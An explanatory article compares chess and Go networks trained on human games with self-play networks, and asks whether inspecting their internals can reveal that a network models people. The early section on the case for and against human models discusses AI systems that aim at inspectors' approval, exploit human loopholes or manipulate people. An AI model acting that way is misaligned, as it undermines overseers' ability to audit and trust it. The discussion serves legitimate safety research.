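# Human-imitation and self-play game agents compared: what neural networks learn about people

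## Two ways to train a game agent, and the question they can help answer

Neural networks that play board games learn in one of two main ways. Some learn to predict the moves people chose in recorded games between people. Others learn only from games they play against themselves. Researchers have built both kinds for chess, Go and Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game.

Both kinds of agent learn the same rules, so comparing them can help answer whether an observer can tell from a network's internals that it models people, rather than agents in general or only the game. A network that predicts people well must hold some information about them, but that information is mixed with, among other things, the rules, winning tactics and expectations about what any sensible opponent would do. These are hard to tell apart in a single network, but the observer can compare it with a second network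 trained without human data.

### The case for and against human models

The question matters to AI safety because researchers disagree about whether advanced systems should model people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, urged caution about doing so. They used "human models" to mean both learned models of what people value or approve of and models that imitate human thinking or behaviour more broadly.

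Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an audit is less independent when the system being audited has a model of people. Suppose an advanced system designs a transit network for a city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned nothing about people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, since the system had no way to aim at the inspectors' approval. If it has a model of what people approve of, looking good is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, whose high mark then reveals less about how well the student knows the subject. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the inspectors' judgement (how much one reveals about the other).

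Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming error reverses a system's objective, the result seems less dangerous when the objective concerns abstract puzzles than when it concerns human preferences. A system that misbehaves for any reason can do more damage if it can work out which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, and they place human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". More speculatively, they suggest that a detailed simulation of a person might itself deserve moral consideration, and that a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts of its own, although they expect the extra risk from this to be small.

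Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system with no model of people is hard to use, because most tasks are difficult to specify without referring to what people want. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also objected that when people oversee how a system reasons and give feedback on it, the system will probably learn about those people in order to satisfy them. Developers who want to keep human models out would therefore have to give up this oversight, even though Shah expected the oversight could make AI much safer. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would build safe and useful AI with very little human modelling.

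Garrabrant's reasons later shifted towards what an inspector can detect. An inspector may be able to tell whether a network reasons about physics or about people. It is probably much harder to tell whether a network models people to help them or to manipulate them, so a ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce than a ban on the harmful kind. He also considered reasoning about agents in general risky, though less so. Much of his disagreement with Shah is about how well anyone can oversee a system, which includes reading a network's internals.

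Cohen and Hutter (2025) take a more favourable view of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, so training for close imitation works against that outcome. Most of the counterarguments they rebut involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator for its own ends. Their conclusion is about extinction, however. People deceive and manipulate one another, and a faithful imitator could do the same, so Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation largely remains.

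Games are convenient for testing whether inspection works, because we know in advance from the training data which network could have learned about people. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. A game learned through self-play is a small, well-studied version of such a world, and Garrabrant has named Go as a game that an AI can play without modelling humans.

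### Policy, value and search

These networks take a position as input and produce two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each move. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced the program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), where they write the network as (p, v) = f(s). In this notation, s is the position, p is the list of move probabilities, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

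The policy alone can choose a move immediately. To play better, a program adds a tree search, which explores what might follow each move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a fixed number of simulations from the current position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used 800 per move when they retrained the program to study it. Each simulation follows one line of play, at each step favouring moves with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the line. Good moves gradually collect more visits, and each move's final share of visits is usually a better guide to play than the original policy.

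### Two training signals

In self-play, the policy learns from these visit counts. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays both sides of each game with the help of search. For every position it stores the distribution of visits, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The sum over all moves a is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares. The last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose the search spends 480 of its 800 simulations on one move, 240 on another and 80 on a third. The targets for those moves are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After training, the policy is closer to these targets, so the next search starts from a better guess and its visit counts make a better target, all without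 human involvement.

A human-trained network can keep the same outputs and almost the same loss. Only the target changes, with the move the person played set to 1 and every other move set to 0. The cross-entropy then simplifies to −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the played move. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. Over millions of games, the policy with the lowest loss reproduces how often people choose each move.

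If three in ten players at some level overlook an attack on their queen in a certain kind of position, the best prediction for a network trained on human games is to give the losing move a probability of about 0.3. In self-play, a search that has found the capture would spend hardly any visits on that move, so the network would learn to give it a probability near zero. The value output of a network trained on human games estimates the chance that one person goes on to beat another, including the effect of later errors, while that of a self-play network estimates the result between two copies of the program.

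The same kind of network can learn from either signal. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture separately on human players' moves, to predict what people would play, and on search statistics from engine self-play, to play as strongly as possible.

People of different ability play different moves, so the human signal also depends on whose games go into the data. The usual measure of ability is the Elo rating, which falls after losses and rises after wins, with larger gains for beating higher-rated opponents. Under the standard formula, a player rated A should average 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game against a player rated B, where a draw counts as half a point. A player with a 200-point rating lead should therefore average about 0.76 points per game. Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. Lichess,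 the free chess site whose games the studies of human play mostly use, rates players with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo. In 2020 the mean Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

### The networks and the games

The best-known human-trained networks belong to the Maia family. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took an AlphaZero-type chess network and trained it on games from Lichess instead of self-play games. They trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia predicts moves without tree search; adding search lowered its accuracy. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network with skill conditioning, meaning that it takes the players' ratings as input and predicts moves for that level. The standard test for such networks is move-matching accuracy,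 the share of positions in which the network's top move is the one the human played. The largest version of Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on their Chessformer design, reaches 57.1%.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard self-play network. Starting with only the rules of each game, the same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion engine with a hand-written evaluation function, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and lost none, although some critics disputed the match conditions. DeepMind has not released the trained network, so researchers elsewhere tend to study Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that follows the same method. Leela has since moved to the Chessformer architecture, which added more than 100 Elo points.

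Go programs used both methods in quick succession. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, recounts that no one had found good hand-written rules for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, and AlphaGo Zero later learned from self-play alone. The open-source engine KataGo now offers a main network trained by self-play and a separate human-imitation network, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as Go's counterpart to Maia. The human-imitation network predicts human moves for a given strength and historical era.

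In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European great power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. A player seldom gets far without allies, so success depends heavily on what the other six will do. In chess, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent is safe against anyone, but there is no such guarantee with seven players. Agents that have only played copies of themselves can also settle into conventions that human partners do not share. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, therefore uses a form of piKL, a planning method that penalises departures from human-like play.

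### Subtracting one network from the other

A human-trained network and a self-play network form a matched pair when they play the same game and are compared on the same positions. If both networks represent something, the rules and strong play were enough to teach it, and it reflects the game or players in general. If only the human-trained network represents it, it may be human-specific knowledge, which is information that helps predict people and that a network would not learn from the rules and strong play alone.

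In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares for the whole game. This follows from the rules, and learning it is useful to both networks. If White captures a knight that a pawn was defending, Black will usually recapture. This is a prediction about a player, but it counts as general agent modelling because it holds for almost any player who is trying to win, human or program. A network can learn it just as well from self-play as from human games.

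A player rated 1100 might take a loose pawn and overlook that a bishop on the far side of the board now attacks the queen. The rules allow the mistake, and strong players avoid it. A network can't learn from these two facts how often players at this level miss that threat, or which other threats they tend to notice. It needs records of people making the error. A weak program is a poor substitute for those records. McIlroy-Young and colleagues weakened Stockfish considerably by limiting it to shallow searches, but even these versions matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones.

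The word "candidate" matters because a feature can look human without coming from people. AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings by itself and played each of them frequently during training. McGrath and colleagues could also read many human concepts from its activations. A human concept here is an idea people use to describe a game, such as king safety or a fork (one piece attacking two others at once). It need not be an idea about people. Finding a representation of king safety in Maia would therefore be weak evidence that Maia models humans.

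A feature found only in Maia may also have nothing to do with human psychology. Weaker players reach positions that strong players avoid, and a network trained on their games may develop features that describe only the board in those positions. Differences in strength, data and architecture between the two agents in a pair, which the next section examines, can also produce such features.

A list of the features that only one network has can also miss some of what that network has learned about people. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, held the position fixed and changed only the rating given to Maia-2. They chose positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. But the network's activations carried information about 172 chess concepts almost equally well at every rating. Part of what Maia-2 has learned about weaker players thus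 seems to lie in how it uses ordinary chess concepts, many of which a self-play network could also have.

### Reading and changing a network's activations

The comparison requires tools that work on activations, the numbers a network's internal layers compute for a given position. Researchers mainly use four such tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the position, such as "White has a fork", from the network's activations. Researchers run the network on many labelled positions, train the probe on the activations from some of them and test it on the rest. A probe may succeed because the property is easy to read from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on random labels for comparison. Even a good result shows only a correlation, since the network may encode the information without using it.

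Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of itself for a task. The researcher removes that part's output, often by setting it to zero or to its average, and checks what changes. If the network gets worse at predicting human blunders but still plays legal, sensible moves, that part probably contributed to predicting blunders in particular.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, for instance the same position with a low and a high rating, and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's predicted move changes to match the first's, the copied activations carry information that affects the choice.

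Probes can only find properties that someone has labeled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of features. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers then look at the positions that activate a feature to work out what it stands for, and they can amplify it to see how the predicted move changes, as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2. Model diffing compares the internal representations of two models to find what one has and the other lacks. One tool for it is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once.

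## How closely the pairs are matched

In a natural experiment, researchers compare two groups that differ in one respect for reasons outside the researchers' control. John Snow did this in his famous study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, but one drew from a dirtier stretch of the Thames, and its customers died at a much higher rate. Since the two sets of customers were otherwise much alike, Snow could blame the water. He could not have done so if the company with the dirtier water had served only the poorer districts.

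To attribute a feature to training on human moves, a researcher needs two networks that are alike in everything else that affects what they learn. None of the pairs below meets this standard. The networks also differ in playing strength, training positions, architecture, size, inputs and the form of the training target. Each of these differences is a confound, because it could also produce a feature found only in the human-trained network.

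### Three pairs

The original Maia and Leela are the obvious pair to compare because Maia reuses Leela's design. Maia is a convolutional network, which passes the same small pattern detectors over every part of the board. It has only 6 blocks of 64 channels (a channel is the output of one detector). McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose this size partly to save computation, and found that a network with 24 blocks of 320 channels predicted moves only slightly better. Leela has since grown and changed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that has 15 layers, uses 1,024 numbers per square in each layer and plays at grandmaster level without search.

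Monroe and colleagues provide a more closely matched pair, Maia-3 and Leela-CF, which share the Chessformer architecture. Chessformer is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, and in each layer a step called attention passes information between them. In Chessformer, the tokens are the 64 squares of the board. For each square, twelve numbers show which of the twelve kinds of piece is there, if any. The input also includes the same information for the seven previous positions.

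How much information passes between two squares depends on their contents and on where they are. Chessformer computes the attention score between squares i and j as

q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij(s)

Here q_i and k_j are vectors computed from the two squares, and d is their length. The second term, which Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias, adds a bonus for that pair of squares. The network calculates the bonuses from a short summary of the whole position s, so they can change during a game. In one part of Leela-CF, the bonuses follow many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves late. The policy output also compares pairs of vectors, one for each starting square and one for each destination, to give a score for every possible move.

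This design suits a comparison because every activation in both networks belongs to a particular square, and both networks use 1,024 numbers per square. But Maia-3 has 8 layers and 79 million parameters, while Leela-CF has 15 layers and 191 million.

Both also learned by supervised training, from a fixed set of examples with known answers. Maia-3 learned from Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels appeared about equally often. Leela-CF learned from games that an earlier Leela network of 100 million parameters played against itself in an April 2024 run, searching 600 nodes per move. This makes Leela-CF a self-play network, although it did not play any of the games itself. Monroe and colleagues kept only the games from after the earlier network's strength had levelled off, and trained Leela-CF to predict the search results and the outcomes.

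The fixed dataset makes the pair more comparable in one way, because neither network's data changed during training, whereas in ordinary self-play the games change as the network improves. But Leela-CF never trained on the weak games from the start of a self-play run, so its training games differ more from Maia-3's in strength and probably in the kinds of positions.

The Go pair comes from *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022). The imitation network learned from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 on the Online Go Server. It uses a convolutional design from *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014). The self-play network is ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019). An early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's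 top 30 professionals.

In the table, each cell gives the human-trained network first.

| | Original Maia / Leela BT4 | Maia-3 / Leela-CF | Go imitation network / ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Imitates players rated 1100 to 1900 / grandmaster level without search | Imitates players at the rating supplied / very strong without search | About 1900 / superhuman with search |
| Training games | 12 million human games per rating band / self-play | Human blitz games / fixed set of an earlier network's self-play games | 228,000 human games / about 20 million self-play games |
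| Architecture | Convolutional, 6 blocks / transformer, 15 layers | Chessformer, 8 layers / Chessformer, 15 layers | Both convolutional, but of different designs |
| Inputs | Position and 12 previous half-moves / position, 7 previous positions and rule information | Position, 7 previous positions and both players' ratings / position, 7 previous positions and rule information | Position only / position and partial history |
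| Policy target | Move played / search visits | Move played / search visits | Move played / search visits |

### Playing strength

Weak and strong players may need different features, whether they learned from human games or from self-play. A weak player might judge whether a piece is safe by counting its attackers and defenders, while a strong network might use a more exact method. If a researcher found a counting feature in Maia but not in Leela, the difference could come from Maia's weaker play rather than from its training on human games.

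The moves these networks choose seem to depend heavily on their strength. McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often different networks picked the same move. A Leela version rated 3200 on the project's internal scale agreed with a version rated 2700 in 62% of positions. It agreed with the Maia network trained on games by 1900-rated human players in 63%, but with a Leela version rated 1600 in only 36%.

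Strength can also change while the resemblance to human play stays the same. Tian and colleagues tracked how often ELF OpenGo predicted the moves of professional Go players. The rate reached about 46% after roughly 125,000 of 1.5 million training batches, then stayed there while the program kept improving. Researchers could therefore compare two versions of ELF that differ greatly in strength but match professionals about equally often, to see which features depend on strength alone.

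### Positions seen in training

A game between beginners may continue until one side has a lone king against two queens. A self-play program that resigns lost games would seldom reach such a position. A feature that helps with these endings might therefore appear only in the network trained on human games.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks on positions from human games, but used Stockfish's evaluations as targets instead of the players' moves. This helps to separate the effect of human positions from that of human moves. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million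 parameters, takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. It plays by evaluating every legal move and choosing the best. Without search, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

If Maia and the network of Ruoss and colleagues both have a feature that Leela lacks, human positions may have been enough to produce it, because the Ruoss network never learned to predict human moves. If only Maia has the feature, human positions alone are a less likely explanation.

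The comparison is still imperfect because this network also differs from Maia in strength, architecture and output. Human ideas about chess may have reached the network through Stockfish, whose evaluation was trained using an earlier version that had human-written rules. But those rules describe good chess, so they would pass on human concepts but not predictions of what people do.

Even the frequency of positions in training can affect how many puzzles a network solves. Ruoss and colleagues trained two small networks on the same labelled positions. The first was trained with every distinct position sampled equally often, and it solved 83% of test puzzles. The second was trained with positions sampled as often as they occur in real games, so common openings were repeated many times, and it solved only 50%.

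Testing both networks on the same positions does not remove the problem, because those positions may be familiar to one network and strange to the other. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they probed the 270-million-parameter network for six human concepts in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. One concept was the knight outpost, a secure advanced square for a knight. A probe trained on standard chess detected outposts with 84% accuracy in standard positions and 72% in positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

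Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The fall could also have occurred because the probe had learned only from standard positions. Probes trained on Chess960 did no better, but the dataset held only 240 Chess960 positions in total. Either way, testing on only one kind of position could mislead researchers about which concepts a network has. Maia and Leela therefore need testing on positions from both human games and self-play.

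### Architecture and size

A small network may use one broad feature where a large network has several narrow ones. A tool that lists features could then report the broad feature as exclusive to the small network. When comparing the original Maia with BT4, a reader could easily mistake this effect of network size for a simpler, more human view of the board.

A network's design can also create features directly. Clark and Storkey forced the filters in their Go network to be symmetrical, so that reflecting the board reflects the prediction. If a researcher found symmetrical features in such a network but not in ELF OpenGo, the symmetry would come from the designers' choice, not from anything the players did.

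Networks with different architectures can learn very different amounts from the same data. When Ruoss and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-like convolutional network on their data, it solved 17% of test puzzles, compared with 83% for a transformer. They had not tuned the convolutional network and expected a more specialised one to do much better.

Maia-3 and Leela-CF avoid most of this problem, but it is unclear which of Maia-3's 8 layers to compare with which of Leela-CF's 15. In the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, probes for human concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only about 50 to 65% by layer 15. If only layer 7 of each network were compared, a concept might seem to be missing from one network when it was just easier to read in another layer. It is safer to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other.

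### Ratings, history and other inputs

Maia-3 receives the ratings of both players, and Leela-CF does not. Monroe and colleagues turn a rating k into a vector by mixing two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the mixture is 70% weak and 30% strong. The network adds this mixture to the input for every square. A probe could probably recover the rating from Maia-3's activations but not from Leela-CF's, though this alone would show only that Maia-3 retains its input. A feature would count as knowledge about people only if it connected the rating to something players do, such as overlooking a certain kind of threat.

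Leela-CF also receives inputs that Maia-3 does not, namely castling rights, markers for repeated positions and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Maia-3 therefore has to infer from the board and recent moves whether a player can still castle, and it might develop a feature for this that Leela-CF does not need. Only the human-trained network would have this feature, and it would help predict human moves, but it would concern only the rules.

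Earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and habits, and including them improves Maia-3's predictions. Maia-3 and Leela-CF receive the same amount of history, but the two Go networks do not. Clark and Storkey left out previous moves because they worried that a network would learn to play near the latest ones instead of judging the position. If only the human-trained network in a pair had history, a feature for replying near the opponent's last move could be mistaken for evidence about human attention. In the Go pair, only the self-play network, ELF OpenGo, has history. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that different inputs may explain why its activations better predicted when commentators mentioned *ko*, a situation in which players could otherwise recapture the same stones for ever.

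### One recorded move or a distribution of visits

A human game records one move for each position, while a search gives a share of its visits to every move it considered. With unlimited data this difference wouldn't matter, because the recorded moves would average out to the share of players who choose each one.

Most chess positions outside the opening occur only once, so the human-trained network sees only one human move for each and has to estimate move probabilities from similar positions. This may favour broad features, such as how exposed the king looks, over finer distinctions that a network could learn from the full distribution of moves in each position. A researcher might mistake the broad feature for a human way of judging positions when it came from noisy labels.

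Ruoss and colleagues found that the form of the training target can have a large effect. They trained networks on 40 million examples each, all with Stockfish as the teacher. The network that learned only Stockfish's best move finished 264 Elo points below the one that learned the value of each position. The researchers suggest that much of this gap may arise because the best move alone gives no information about the alternatives.

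### Controls that would help

Weaker checkpoints, copies of a self-play network saved earlier in training, help control for strength. If a feature appears in Maia and a weaker Leela but not in the strongest Leela, weak play is enough to explain it. For Go, Facebook AI (2019) released 1,500 intermediate ELF OpenGo models along with their 20 million self-play games. Researchers should match strength without search, because search adds strength that is not in the network's activations. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero's policy alone scored 1777, and the full program with 400 simulations per move scored 2470.

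Checkpoints are less useful for Leela-CF, because an early one would be a half-trained imitator of strong play rather than a network that learned from weak self-play. A better control would be a new Chessformer trained on games from the beginning of a Leela run.

Another control is to train a human-trained network twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set its starting parameters and the order of its examples. The two copies would have the same data and design, so any differences between their features would come from chance. The differences between Maia-3 and Leela-CF would have to be clearly larger than these to be attributed to anything else. This control is practical, since the largest Maia-3 took about a week to train on eight A100 graphics processors.

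To control for positions, researchers can keep the human positions and replace the human moves with engine moves. Ruoss and colleagues already trained a small network to predict Stockfish's best move in positions from human games. They also released the labelled positions, which would take a single copy of Stockfish more than 8,800 days to label. A close match to Maia-3 would require training a Chessformer on such labels. The released data don't include the positions that came before each labelled one, so those would have to come from the original Lichess games.

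A network trained on Stockfish's best moves would still be much stronger than most of the players Maia-3 imitates. Researchers could reduce this gap by taking the labels from a weaker self-play checkpoint. They would run the checkpoint's search on each human position and sample one move in proportion to its visit count. They could also use checkpoints of several strengths and give the network the checkpoint's strength as an input in place of the human rating. The resulting network would have the same architecture, positions and form of target as Maia-3, and similar strength. The main remaining difference would be whether people or a program chose the moves, so a feature found in Maia-3 but not in this network would be much better evidence of human-specific knowledge than a feature found in Maia-3 but not in Leela-CF.

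## Predicting human moves in chess

People often play good moves, so a network that has never seen a human game can still predict many of their moves. The best versions of Leela pick the move the human played in more than 40% of positions, from an average of over 30 legal moves. Networks trained on human games do up to about ten percentage points better. A feature that exists only in the human-trained network and holds human-specific knowledge should help explain those extra points.

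### Maia against the engines

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested their nine Maia networks on Lichess games from December 2019, a month they had kept out of the training data. They built a separate test set for each rating band, with 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions. They left out the first five moves by each player, because many players have memorised their openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which can be close to random.

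Versions of Stockfish limited to search depths between 1 and 15 matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Eight versions of Leela, saved at different stages of training, matched at most 46%. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, to almost 53%.

Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players near the level it had trained on, and less accurately for weaker or stronger players. The engines showed no such peak. For example, one fairly strong version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The Maia networks had therefore learned something about particular levels of play as well as about chess players in general.

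Adding a small tree search of ten simulations to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and more simulations made no further difference. Search probably lowers accuracy because it favours moves that hold up under calculation over the mistakes people make.

Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones. It also held for human moves of almost every quality, including blunders. But the lead was smaller for stronger players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the Maia-2 network with three versions of Leela on three groups of players. For players rated up to 1600, Maia-2 matched 51.7% of moves and the best Leela version matched 40.5%. For players rated above 2000, the figures were 53.9% and 48.7%. Strong players more often choose the move an engine would choose, so training on human games improves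 predictions less. The effects of human-specific features should therefore be easiest to find in the moves of weaker players.

The gap between Maia and Leela in predicting human moves may overstate how much Maia represents that Leela does not, because Leela was not trained to predict people. A researcher could freeze Leela's internal layers and train only a new output layer on human moves. If this closed most of the gap, most of the information needed to predict people would already be in Leela's internal layers. The remaining gap would be a better measure of what Maia has added.

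### Later networks and new test sets

Maia-3's 57.1% is not directly comparable with Maia's 53% because they come from different test sets. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built the set used for Maia-3 in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, to test their own human-trained network, Allie. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games (about three to five minutes per player) played in 2022. On these positions, Maia-2 scores 52.0%, and the original Maia, using the version closest to the players' rating for each prediction, scores 51.6%.

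In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) later tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026, which it could not have trained on. It scored 57.5% on blitz games under the usual exclusions. When they added slower games, faster "bullet" games, and moves made in time trouble, it scored 55.5%.

| Test positions | Stockfish | Leela | Maia | Maia-2 | Allie | Maia-3 |
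|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019, by rating band | 33–41% | up to 46% | 46–53% | – | – | – |
| December 2019, average of three skill groups (best version of each engine and of Maia) | 40.4% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 53.3% | – | – |
| Blitz, 2022 | – | – | 51.6% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| Blitz, May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 57.5% |
| All speeds, May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 55.5% |

Maia-3's accuracy on the 2022 blitz games is about five percentage points higher than Maia-2's. Monroe and colleagues report intermediate results that allow a rough breakdown of the gain. A 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 that saw no earlier positions scored 54.0%, two points more than Maia-2, which has over four times as many parameters. Some of those two points may come from the training data, since Maia-2 learned from slower games than those in the test. Seeing earlier positions raised the small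 network's score to 55.4%, and making the network larger raised it to 57.1%.

No network can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and one player may choose differently on different days. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weaker players has already levelled off at around 50%.

Move-matching accuracy also does not capture everything a network has learned about errors. If 40% of players in a position find the best move, 30% blunder and the rest play other moves, a network that predicts exactly these shares counts as wrong every time someone blunders, because its top choice is the best move. Perplexity uses the whole prediction. It is e raised to the average of the −log p loss used in training, so a perplexity of 4 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly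 among four moves. Tang and colleagues reduced perplexity from 4.67 for the best Maia network to 4.07 for Maia-2.

### Why weakened engines make different mistakes

A chess program can be as weak as a beginner but make its mistakes in different positions. When Stockfish searches to a depth of four, it examines nearly every sequence of four half-moves that matters but misses what happens afterwards. A beginner has no such fixed limit, and may overlook a bishop across the board that can take the queen on the next move, then correctly work out a long series of forced exchanges.

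This may be why McIlroy-Young and colleagues found so little connection between Stockfish's search depth and how often it matched human moves. Stockfish matched them more often at depth 1 than at depth 5, and its scores at depths 11, 13 and 15 were almost the same despite clear differences in strength. The strongest versions predicted moves best for nearly every group of players, including the weakest.

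Leela's early versions are weak for another reason. They have not yet learned to judge positions. They resembled the weakest players slightly more than the strong ones, but matched only 26% to 37% of the weakest players' moves. A Leela rated 1000 on the project's own scale chose the same move as one rated 3200 in 28% of positions, while the Maia networks for players rated 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65%.

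Human players seem to keep many of their choices as they improve, while a self-play network replaces most of its choices. The 65% figure probably overstates this difference, because each Maia network picks the most common move at its level and leaves out errors that only a few players make. The difference still matters when researchers use an early Leela as a control for weak play, because that network will have features for its own kinds of mistakes, which may not resemble a person's.

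### Which moves each network prefers

Accuracy shows how often the networks differ, but not which kinds of moves they prefer. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, examined these preferences by having Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish. They used the Maia network for players rated 1900 and ran both networks without search. When the two suggested different moves, a program chose one at random. They collected 10,000 pairs of conflicting suggestions and checked them for biases described in *Invisible Chess Moves*, a book about good moves that people overlook.

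The book describes three groups of biases. People favour aggressive moves, such as captures and checks. They follow rules they learned in chess clubs, such as castling and bringing out their pieces. They also tend to overlook moves that go backwards or stay near the side of the board.

Maia suggested captures, checks and castling more often than Leela did. It also moved its knights, bishops and queen more often and made fewer moves on the flanks. These differences fit the book's account of human players, but Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move backwards.

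Maia may have failed to learn this bias, or players rated 1900 may not have much of it. The measure could also be flawed. People are supposed to miss good backward moves, but Shoresh and Loewenstein counted every backward move, including simple retreats of attacked pieces, which are easy to find. A more direct test would use positions from human games in which the best move is a retreat and compare how often people, Maia and Leela miss it.

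The preferences that did appear also have more than one possible explanation. The positions came from games between programs, so there were no human moves to compare with. A weak player of any kind might favour captures and checks because their benefits are immediate. Shoresh and Loewenstein used Leela networks of several strengths but do not report which one supplied these moves, so some of the differences may come from playing strength.

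Another of their experiments controlled for strength more closely. Playing alone against the same Stockfish, Maia averaged 0.40 points per game and a weak Leela averaged 0.35. A team that chose between their moves at random scored between the two. Shoresh and Loewenstein then trained a third network to choose whose move to play from the position alone, and this team scored 0.54. Maia and Leela must therefore be better in different kinds of positions, even when they are about equally strong. No simple property, such as the number of pieces or the freedom of the king, separated the two kinds of position well.

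### Ratings and the clock

Some information helps predict a person's move without changing which move is best. If giving a network this information improves its predictions, the network has probably learned something about players as well as the board.

When Tang and colleagues kept the positions the same but changed the rating of the player to move, Maia-2 changed its prediction in up to 22% of positions. Changing the opponent's rating changed up to 6% of predictions. People may play more cautiously against strong opponents, or the opponent's rating may be another clue to the player's strength, since Lichess usually pairs players of similar ability.

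Maia-2's predictions also change more smoothly with player rating than those of the original Maia networks. The probability it gives to the best move rises at every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original networks. Because those networks were trained separately, one may predict a good move, the one for the next rating level a terrible mistake, and the one after that the good move again.

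The clock matters too, but the Maia networks cannot learn how people play in time trouble because their training data leaves out every move after a player first drops below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu included those moves and trained two nearly identical networks on the Chessformer design. One received the time control, both clocks and recent thinking times, and the other received zeros in their place. The network with the timing information was 0.73 points more accurate overall, and 2.45 points more accurate when players had less than 5% of their time left.

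Dziwniel and Lu then changed the clock while keeping the board the same. In positions where people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered 11.6% of the time, and moves sampled from the network's predicted probabilities were blunders 11.4% of the time. When the researchers gave the network the same positions with comfortable clock times, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Only the clock inputs had changed, so they must have caused the drop.

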